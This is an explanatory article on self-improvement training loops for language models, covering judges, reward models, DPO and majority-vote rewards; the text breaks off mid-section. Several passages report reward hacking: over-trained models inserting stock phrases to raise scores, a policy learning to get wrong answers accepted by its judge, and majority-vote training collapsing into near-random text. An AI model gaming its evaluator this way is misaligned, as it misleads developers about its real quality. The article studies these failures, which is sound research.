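# Iterative self-improvement loops for language models and the risk of training against models that share their blind spots

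## What a self-improvement loop is and which models guide it

In each round of a self-improvement loop, a language model writes text, a scorer rates it, and the model trains on the scored text. The scorer is usually another language model or a second copy of the same one. Developers build these loops because human grading is slow and expensive, and because few people can grade the answers to some hard tasks.

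In one possible round, the model receives a question, such as why bread dough rises, and writes four answers. A judge, which is a language model with a marking scheme in its prompt, scores each answer from 0 to 5. Its scores vary between attempts, so it grades every answer three times, and the averages are 4.3, 3.0, 2.7 and 1.3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Once a few thousand questions have produced a few thousand pairs, a training step changes the model's weights to make answers like the better ones more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely. The changed model writes the answers for the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran a loop like this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using one model as both writer and judge. Their marking scheme gave one point each for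 relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness, although expertise is close to it.

The 4.3 is a proxy score, the number that the scorer outputs and training pushes up. The true score is the quality that the developers actually want to improve. Nobody can measure that for every answer, so careful developers estimate it with an anchor, which is an outside check of correctness or quality that neither the model in training nor its scorer can influence. The anchor can be an answer key, a test suite that runs a piece of code, or ratings from people who do not know which model wrote each answer.

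### The policy and its guidance models

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions (here, the next piece of text). A guidance model is any model whose scores, choices or probabilities steer the policy's training. The three kinds are judges, reward models and reference models.

A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, and it can give its reasons in words. Editing the prompt can be enough to change the standard it applies.

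A reward model has no such instructions. It learns from a large set of preferences and gives each answer a single number. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained theirs on crowdworkers' choices between two answers. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

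P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A large lead can also go to the worse answer. In one test item, the reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer about US presidential elections that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) over an answer that admitted ignorance.

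A reference model is often an earlier copy of the policy, and it does not grade outputs. Training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model because a reward model or judge may be reliable only on text that resembles what it has seen before, so a high score may mean very little once the policy is far from its starting point.

The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. For each possible answer, take the policy's probability, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, and add up the results. Suppose a question has only two answers, yes and no, and the reference model gives each 50%. After a round of training the policy says yes 90% of the time. The divergence is

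0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. An unchanged policy would have a divergence of 0, and one that always said yes would reach 0.69, the maximum here. A policy that always said no would reach 0.69 as well. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and it cannot separate an improvement from damage.

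The divergences at each step add up, so the total for a long answer can reach tens of nats. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is chosen by the developers and can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. By the formula above, a lead of 0.1 points turns a 50% preference into 52.5%. They said the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. To judge whether a loop's KL penalty had much effect, readers therefore need to know how large it was.

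Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduces the memory and computation this training needs. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that the older procedure holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. That procedure also needs newly generated answers at every training step. DPO trains on a stored set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

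It can do so because of a piece of algebra. For the objective "reward minus β times KL divergence", the best possible policy gives each answer the reference model's probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In a preference pair it cancels. Developers can then put the two logarithms into the preference formula in place of r(A) and r(B), and adjust the policy until it predicts the marked choices. In effect, training raises the better answer's probability relative to the reference model and lowers the worse answer's. DPO gets rid of the separate reward model, but somebody or something must still decide which answer in each pair is better, and any mistakes in those decisions go straight into the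 policy.

### What changes from round to round

Some systems described as self-improving never change the model's weights. Instead, the model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, or a program edits the prompt used for later questions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), calls this inference refinement. The survey also includes test-time training in this category, although it changes the weights temporarily while the model works on a query. Errors are easier to contain when they don't enter the weights permanently. A bad rewrite spoils one answer, and a bad prompt sits in a file where someone can read and delete it. A bad weight update can't be read and deleted this way, and the updated model goes on to write the next round's training data.

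Guidance models can also stay frozen or change during the loop. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy then trains against that reward model, which stays frozen. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model learned from an early policy's outputs, most of which deserved low rewards, so its scores match human preferences less well once the policy reaches higher rewards. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human comparisons, which is expensive, or on another model's labels. When the policy is its own judge, every weight update also changes the judge, whether or not anyone intended it.

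A frozen judge applies the same standard in every round, so its scores can be compared across rounds, though they may become less accurate. If the judge is updated, a rise from 3 to 4 could come from better answers or from more lenient scoring. Updating the reference model creates a similar problem, because a penalty for moving away from the last round's policy does not limit the total distance from the original one.

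### Origins and current divisions

Most parts of the loop date from 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. Each round restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The answer key is a weak check because it covers only the final answer, and with five options, poor reasoning will sometimes reach the right one. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, and notes that it often makes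 calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, much worse. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues kept human graders for RLHF but retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly every week, using the newest policies to generate answers for people to compare. To check that the gain did not come simply from more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size, one with only early comparisons and one that also included comparisons from later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

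*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's. People wrote 16 principles. A model criticised its own answers to hostile prompts using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote them. This alone would be inference refinement, but the team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. Next, a feedback model picked the less harmful of two answers for each of 182,831 prompts. A reward model learned from those choices and from 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which people still made. When the feedback model reasoned aloud before choosing, its choices came out almost certain, and the team had to restrict the probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the policy from learning extreme responses. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues used one model as both judge and policy, arguing that a frozen reward model limits how much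 the policy can learn.

Yang and colleagues now define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the outputs of earlier ones. The weekly human comparisons would not count under this definition, but outside judges and reward models are allowed. Yang and colleagues divide the field into five parts: data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation, refinement of answers at the time of use, and automatic evaluation, which runs alongside the other four. Within model optimisation, "direct optimisation" is a single update on a fixed dataset, "self-generated optimisation" is a repeated cycle of generating, scoring and updating, and "self-evolving optimisation" covers systems that also rewrite their own training procedure or surrounding software.

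The bread-dough loop is a form of self-generated optimisation. Its reward can come from a rule of thumb such as a majority vote among several answers, from a model, or from a check against an answer key or a running program. The form of the reward largely determines the training method. A pass-or-fail filter leads to fine-tuning on whatever passed, a ranking leads to DPO or a variant, and a numerical score leads to reinforcement learning.

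### Three ways a rising score can mislead

A proxy score can rise while the true score stalls or falls. Overfitting to an evaluator, evaluator drift and the amplification of shared errors can each cause this. They need different remedies but are easy to confuse, because the training curve may look the same in every case.

A model overfits to an evaluator when it learns to produce features that raise that evaluator's score without making its answers better. In the *Constitutional AI* experiments, Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models could put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to hostile prompts, even as their reward kept rising.

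An evaluator that was not used in training can often expose this. In the RLHF work, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other only to check it. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with higher scores from the model used to train the policy. Bai and colleagues noted that the test is not conclusive, since both reward models may fail in the same places.

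Evaluator drift is a change over rounds in what a guidance model rewards, away from the standard the developers set. Suppose a team retrains its judge every round on the newest answers, which keep getting longer. By round five, the judge gives a 5 to a rambling answer that it would have given a 3 in round one, even though its written instructions haven't changed. A frozen judge cannot drift in this sense, though it may grade new kinds of answers badly. The simplest way to check an updated judge for drift is to have it regrade a fixed set of old answers after every update.

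A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the policy makes and the guidance model accepts, and training can amplify it. Suppose a car drives out at 30 km/h and back along the same road at 60 km/h, and the policy usually gives the average speed as 45 km/h, when the right answer is 40. A judge built from the same model makes the same mistake, so it marks 45 as correct and 40 as wrong, and each round of training makes 45 more likely.

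The judge in this case has not been fooled by a stock phrase, and its standard has not changed, so grading old answers again would only reproduce the old marks. A second judge might help, but not if it makes the same mistake. There is some reason to worry about using judges from the same family. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges systematically favour the outputs of related models, and note that self-improvement pipelines often use one model family both to generate the data and to evaluate it. An anchor would settle the matter, in this case a few lines of code that divide total distance by total time.

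A judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, gives some idea of the risk, but an average can hide a type of error that the judge always accepts. If a judge accepts every average-speed error and 5% of all other errors, and average-speed errors make up one in fifty of the wrong answers, its overall rate is only about 7%, even though it would reward the average-speed mistake every time.

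## Choosing a signal the model can learn from

When the policy and its judge are copies of the same model, the judge has no answer key and no information that the policy lacks. Its verdicts can still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who can't integrate a function may be able to differentiate a proposed answer and see whether the original function comes back. Similarly, a model that solves a problem on four attempts out of ten may be able to identify the four correct answers, and training can then make such answers more common.

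### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful a model's own verdicts are with the generation-verification gap. This is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a policy is right 40% of the time and its judge accepts 80% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones. If it also accepts 30% of wrong answers, another 18 get through, so 32 of the 50 accepted answers are right. That is 64%, 24 points above the policy's own accuracy. If it accepts 70% of wrong answers, 42 get through, and only about 43% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering leaves accuracy at 40%.

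In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted).

In the first case, 40/60 × 80/30 gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. A much stricter judge that accepted 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would reach the same 64%, but it would keep 5 answers in 100 instead of 50. The judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to the ratio between these acceptance rates. If the policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 95% of the time, even though its gap is zero.

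A policy that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In the example, 24 points out of a possible 60 is a relative gap of 40%.

They set three conditions for a round to help. The policy's answers must vary in quality, the verdicts must give some information about which answers are better, and the training step must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. The gain in accuracy is then at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses. In their own runs, two models gained more than the gap in the first round because they had learned to put answers in the required format. Anyone judging a reported gain can check for this by scoring the answers with and without strict formatting rules.

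The size of the gap depends on the task and the model. Song and colleagues tested base models (ones without instruction tuning) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method. On trivia questions, which a model can answer only if it remembers the fact, the gap stayed below one point for all four Qwen-2 models, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points, while the three smaller ones had gaps close to zero. Checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, so even a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a particular model to check.

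The gap also shrinks with repeated training. On school maths problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Over the same rounds, the models became less likely to produce at least one right answer across many samples. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

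### What the theory assumes

The data-processing inequality, a standard result, implies that self-training cannot add new information to a model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training saves computation instead. A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to a particular answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

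Suppose a model begins an answer with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. No continuation of "First" has a probability above 30%, but one continuation of "Let" has a probability of 90%. The most likely complete answer therefore begins with "Let" and has a probability of 36%, while no answer beginning with "First" exceeds 18%. A model that always picks the most likely next token will still begin with "First". Huang and colleagues use the word "sharpening" for training that shifts probability towards the answers that score best on some measure of the model's own certainty. The sharpened model writes on its first attempt an answer that it could otherwise have found only by sampling many and comparing them.

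Their proofs use the simplest such measure, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. They analyse two methods. The first samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. For this method, they assume that the policy is flexible enough to represent the distribution of those selected answers (realizability) and that the original model gives its most likely answer a reasonable probability (coverage). An answer that turns up once in a thousand samples takes thousands of samples to find, and they prove that in the worst case no method that works by sampling and scoring can avoid drawing so many.

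The second method applies a variant of DPO to the same reward. It also needs a margin (the most likely answer must be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed factor) and a limit on how far any candidate policy's probabilities can differ from the original model's. A version that deliberately explores unusual answers does not need coverage, but it still needs the margin, as well as bounded log-probabilities and extra structure in the class of models.

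None of these assumptions connects probability to correctness. Huang and colleagues tested that connection by sampling up to 50 answers per prompt and keeping the most likely one. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every pairing of model and task, and often more accurate than picking the most likely token at each step. In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on its own most likely answers raised its accuracy by 19% on competition maths and by 2% on school maths, relative to token-by-token selection. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which a team without labels would have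 trouble identifying.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds. In their loop, the reward is the current policy's log-probability for an answer, and the current policy also serves as the reference model for the next update. They prove an upper limit on the share of prompts where, after T rounds, the policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

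1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability for its most likely answer. κ₀ is large when the starting policy gives even its most likely answers low probability. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is how they explain why several rounds can succeed where one fails. They prove that after a single round, the worst-case failure rate can't be much lower than √(κ₀/n).

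The strong assumptions concern the other two symbols, c and γ. Here c is the lowest probability that any policy in the loop gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, that a top answer has over the runner-up. Both must stay above zero in every round, including for policies that training has not yet produced. The proof also assumes realizability and a sufficiently small KL penalty.

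The theorem guarantees that the policy will concentrate its probability, but not that it will do so on a correct answer. Suppose the policy answers the earlier average-speed question with 45, which is wrong, 60% of the time and with 40, which is correct, the rest of the time. With β at 1, a much heavier penalty than the theorem allows, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them. The wrong answer goes from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the policy had started with 60% on the right answer, that answer would have risen just as fast, and both runs would count as successes by the theorem's standard. Fu and colleagues present their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. It does protect a model that starts out undecided, but not one that starts out wrong. It also doesn't directly cover the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, in which the judge followed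 a marking scheme and could give a low score to an answer that the policy was likely to produce.

### Comparing the signals

Log-probability is one of several signals that a team could use, and the cheapest ones bring in the least from outside.

| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Someone must write it; running it is cheap | Code, puzzles, maths with a checkable answer | Thin tests pass bad code; strict formats reject good answers |
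| Human labels | The highest per answer | Anything people can judge | Annotators miss errors in long or specialist answers |
| Separate reward model | Many comparisons first, then cheap | Answers like those in its training data | It favours a style of answer on every prompt |
| Judge from another family | At least one extra model call per answer | Anything a prompt can describe | Errors that both families make |
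| Policy as its own judge | The same calls, but no second model to obtain | Anything a prompt can describe | Errors it can't recognise in its own work |
| Majority vote | Almost nothing if training already samples many answers | Questions with short answers that a program can match | A popular wrong answer wins |
| Model's confidence | Almost nothing | Any text | Confident errors win |

The evidence favours the judge from another family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, using the same measure as the worked example. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The gain was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong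 answers from themselves or their own family, but not from other families.

This qualifies Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gained more from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues saw sizeable gains from self-checking in older families such as Llama 3, but almost none in the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. They think this is because reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. Such phrases don't prove that the models checked anything, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, a team that starts from a reasoning model may gain little from having it check its own answers again.

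A team with only one model can get a little more from it by varying the prompt. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking for a verdict produced only weakly correlated scores. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the gap for the largest Qwen-2 model to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single check.

### Learning from a judge without an answer key

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and they tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's rewards diverged from the real success rate. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when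 a program checked the answers. Although the policy learned without an answer key, the researchers used the checking program to see which versions of the prompt had failed, and they rewrote the prompt to reduce false positives.

On a set of simple integration problems, the same kind of judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. By the formula above, these error rates multiply the odds of a right answer by nine. The policy did keep improving, although the false-positive rate rose gradually during training.

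They then had the model write its own practice problems for the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus contest. After training on these, it reached 43% on the qualifying exam before levelling off, which they describe as an 8% improvement on the base model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so the one-point gap is smaller than a single question. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra reasoning trainingAimproved from 50% to 67%. A judge can therefore help a policy improve even if it is worse than the policy at solving the problems, at least in calculus, where answers can be checked by differentiation.

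### Votes and confidence as rewards

Majority voting needs no judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question 32 times and rewarded every answer that agreed with the most common one. At its peak, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three held-out maths contests. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers.

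With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept producing gains. The reward and the KL divergence both jumped when accuracy fell. By then the policy was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. That behaviour wins every vote, so the reward did not discourage it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the same tendency exists on a single question, where a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

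Confidence rewards have done worse. The usual version, self-certainty, is higher the further the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares it with majority voting in long training runs. Only one model, a small one specialised in maths, stayed stable, and this was on maths problems under majority voting. With self-certainty as the reward, training that model on maths collapsed after about 200 steps.

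The two kinds of collapse also do different damage. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that confidence rewards concentrated the model's probability on a small set of tokens. Majority voting mostly corrupted the final answer and left the reasoning before it intact, so scores on other tasks such as coding hardly changed. But Shafayat and colleagues saw the reasoning turn into noise, so a team shouldn't count on it staying intact.

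*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reports the same rise and fall with every vote-based and confidence-based reward tested. The timing of the collapse depended less on the training settings than on the starting model, in particular whether it tended to be confident when it was right. Training on very small datasets avoided the collapse. In a preliminary test on problems where checking is easier than solving, a reward based on having the model verify solutions also avoided it.

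None of this explains why voting works so well at first. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) looked at 66 hard test problems on which their base model's majority answer was wrong. After they trained the model with majority-vote rewards on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. This suggests that the reward does more than make each question's majority answer more likely, since that alone should leave wrong majorities wrong.

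Their explanation is that each training step adds together the adjustments from a whole batch of questions, so one wrong label does little harm. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels become dangerous when many of them push the model in the same direction, because their effects then add up instead of cancelling out.

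To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers and measured the cosine between the update that true labels would produce and the update from corrupted labels. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced the expected update to 60% of its size but left the cosine at about 1. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, and the cosine dropped to 0.29. When they flipped 31% of the labels by this rule, the cosine was slightly negative, so training would have made the model worse.

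Majority voting mislabelled 7.5% of the answers but had a cosine of 0.997, because its mistakes differed from question to question. The cosine was slightly lower for an off-the-shelf reward model (0.982) and a length-adjusted confidence reward (0.969), both of which favour a certain kind of answer on every question.

A judge's false-positive rate therefore matters less than whether its false positives have something in common. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random may do little harm, unlike one that always accepts the same kind of error.

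This result comes from a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and Wilson and colleagues reported only up to step 20, while the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw came hundreds of steps later. Even over nine early steps, the voting errors built up slightly faster than random errors would. Training on true labels also worked better. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, it raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. Single-answer accuracy rose by 26 points with true labels and 24 with majority-vote training. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have reached by vote.

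The two teams also disagree about where the votes should come from. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model before training began, and found that this prevented the collapse with little loss of performance. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the useful update. Both may be right, because Wilson and colleagues measured single updates and Shafayat and colleagues measured whole runs. Votes from the original model look like the safer choice for a long run.

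### Errors that a model can neither fix nor detect

A judge is most valuable on the questions that the policy gets wrong, and some evidence suggests that a judge similar to the policy is weakest on those same questions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 500 difficult user requests, most of them about code, maths or logic, and planted errors in a strong model's answers. One planted error made a database command delete all users instead of only inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback describing how to fix the error.

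One experiment tested whether a model that fails to fix an error also struggles to judge fixes for it. It used cases where Qwen3-8B fixed a planted error with feedback but missed it without, so one of its two revisions was clearly better. Gemini 3 Flash had to choose between the revisions. Gemini chose the better one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

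That is still far better than guessing. The difference also doesn't prove that one weakness causes the other, because some errors may be harder for any judge to catch. But it is a problem for self-judging, because the verdicts are least reliable where the policy most needs them. Some judges must give their own answer before they read the policy's, but that doesn't help much if their answer contains the same mistake.

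A stronger judge did better when the gap in ability was large. On Qwen3-8B's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the real fix 81% of the time, against 68% for Qwen3-8B judging itself. On Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and self-judging were both right about 54% of the time. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. It did worse on revisions that also differed in wording and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that it gave too much weight to style.

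User feedback gives the model information it doesn't have. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, up from 86.3%, and Qwen3-8B went from under half to about 80%. Much of that gain is unsurprising, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback and had the solution. Weaker hints, which indicated only that something was wrong, are a more informative test, and they raised Gemini's rate to 89.7% and Qwen's by about 10 points.

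Feedback from 1,000 real conversations also helped, raising the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether an issue had been fixed. Real feedback also needs sorting, since a screening model classed slightly under half of it as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. Even useful feedback can be lost when the answers are scored. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on these judgments, but a loop that did would often reward the answer that left out the user's correction.

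## Running a round and updating the reference model

The loop Yuan and colleagues ran in 2024 was the first full demonstration of self-rewarding training, and later methods use it as their baseline. It shows what a team must supply before the first round and how much of the result depends on choices made outside the loop.

### A self-rewarding loop from start to finish

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set contained 3,200 instructions with good answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading, in which the model reads an answer, gives a short justification and ends with a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no written gradings, so the researchers had a fine-tuned model write them and kept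 those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

Each round then followed the bread-dough example, with four answers per prompt and three gradings of each answer. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts in the style of eight examples. After the team discarded pairs with equal scores, the first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, and the team trained the policy on them using DPO with β at 0.1. The rejected answers seem to matter, because adding only high-scoring answers to the training data did not help.

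The loop relied partly on outside judgments. Llama 2-Chat had already learned from a large number of human preferences, and the team used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare checkpoints every 200 steps and decide when to stop.

| Measure | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
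| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from GPT-4 Turbo, across 805 prompts. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench. Both scores rose in each round, while scores on the three tests with answer keys fell. Yuan and colleagues think this is because their prompts had little to do with the skills those tests measure. They also point out that the answers more than doubled in length, which may have raised the win rates. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models' answers. Most likely, the loop taught the model to write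 fuller and more helpful answers without making it correct more often.

The improvement in judging is encouraging because the model received no new grading examples after the start. But the test used human-written answers, so it can't show whether the judge catches the mistakes that later policies make. The wording of the marking scheme mattered far more than a round of training. The same fine-tuned model's agreement with human rankings dropped from 65.1% to 26.6% when the team replaced its additive scheme with a multiple-choice scale, a comparison that can be run before any training.

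### Gains that end after two or three rounds

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of preference training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a third round, and the gains reversed. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and needs no judge prompt. It scores each answer with the reward implied by DPO, β × ln(policy probability / reference probability). In each round, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair. The trained policy then becomes the reference for the next round.

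The raw scores strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character and tuned it until the average length difference was close to zero. They also mixed in pairs from the model's original preference data, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored. An even mix of old and new data worked best for one model, while a mix with one-tenth old data worked best for the other.

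The table gives win rates on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. The "prompted judge" rows come from a loop like the one Yuan and colleagues ran.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
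| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

Llama 3 had gained more than nine points after round two, but one more round removed about three-quarters of that gain. A team that stopped after round two would have reported the full gain. Chen and colleagues note that other self-rewarding work had also reported gains for only about this long, and Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap also closed within two or three rounds.

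The DICE paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have caused the drop. DICE's reward formula may be another cause. From the second round on, it compares the two most recent policies, so an answer scores well if the last update made it more likely. If round one accidentally taught the policy a habit, round two would reward that habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loop with a prompted judge also got worse.

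Two later methods try to keep the preference pairs informative for longer. One of them, *CREAM* (2024), relies less on the preference labels when the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers differently. It was tested with Llama 3 on five benchmarks with answer keys. In the second round of preference training, ordinary self-rewarding with DPO rewards got worse on four of the five benchmarks, while CREAM improved on all five. On school maths, CREAM rose from 78.4% to 81.0% and then 81.7%, while ordinary self-rewarding fell from 78.4% to 78.0% and then 77.5%. A loop with a prompted judge ended below its starting point on four of the five benchmarks. Agreement between successive versions of one model is still a weak check, because both versions can make the same mistake.

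*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the problem that, as the policy improves, nearly all its answers get high scores, and the chosen and rejected answers become hard to tell apart. The method takes rejected answers from a past version of the model and chosen answers from a "future" version that is further along in training. It beat ordinary self-rewarding on every model tested, and taking rejected answers from the past model gave a large part of the benefit on its own. But the two versions' answers may also differ in length or layout, and DPO will reinforce those differences along with any difference in quality.

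### What a new reference does to the DPO loss

DPO's loss shows how a loop can run short of learning signal, and why a new reference restores it. An answer's log-ratio is ln(policy probability / reference probability). For one preference pair,

margin = β × (chosen answer's log-ratio − rejected answer's log-ratio)

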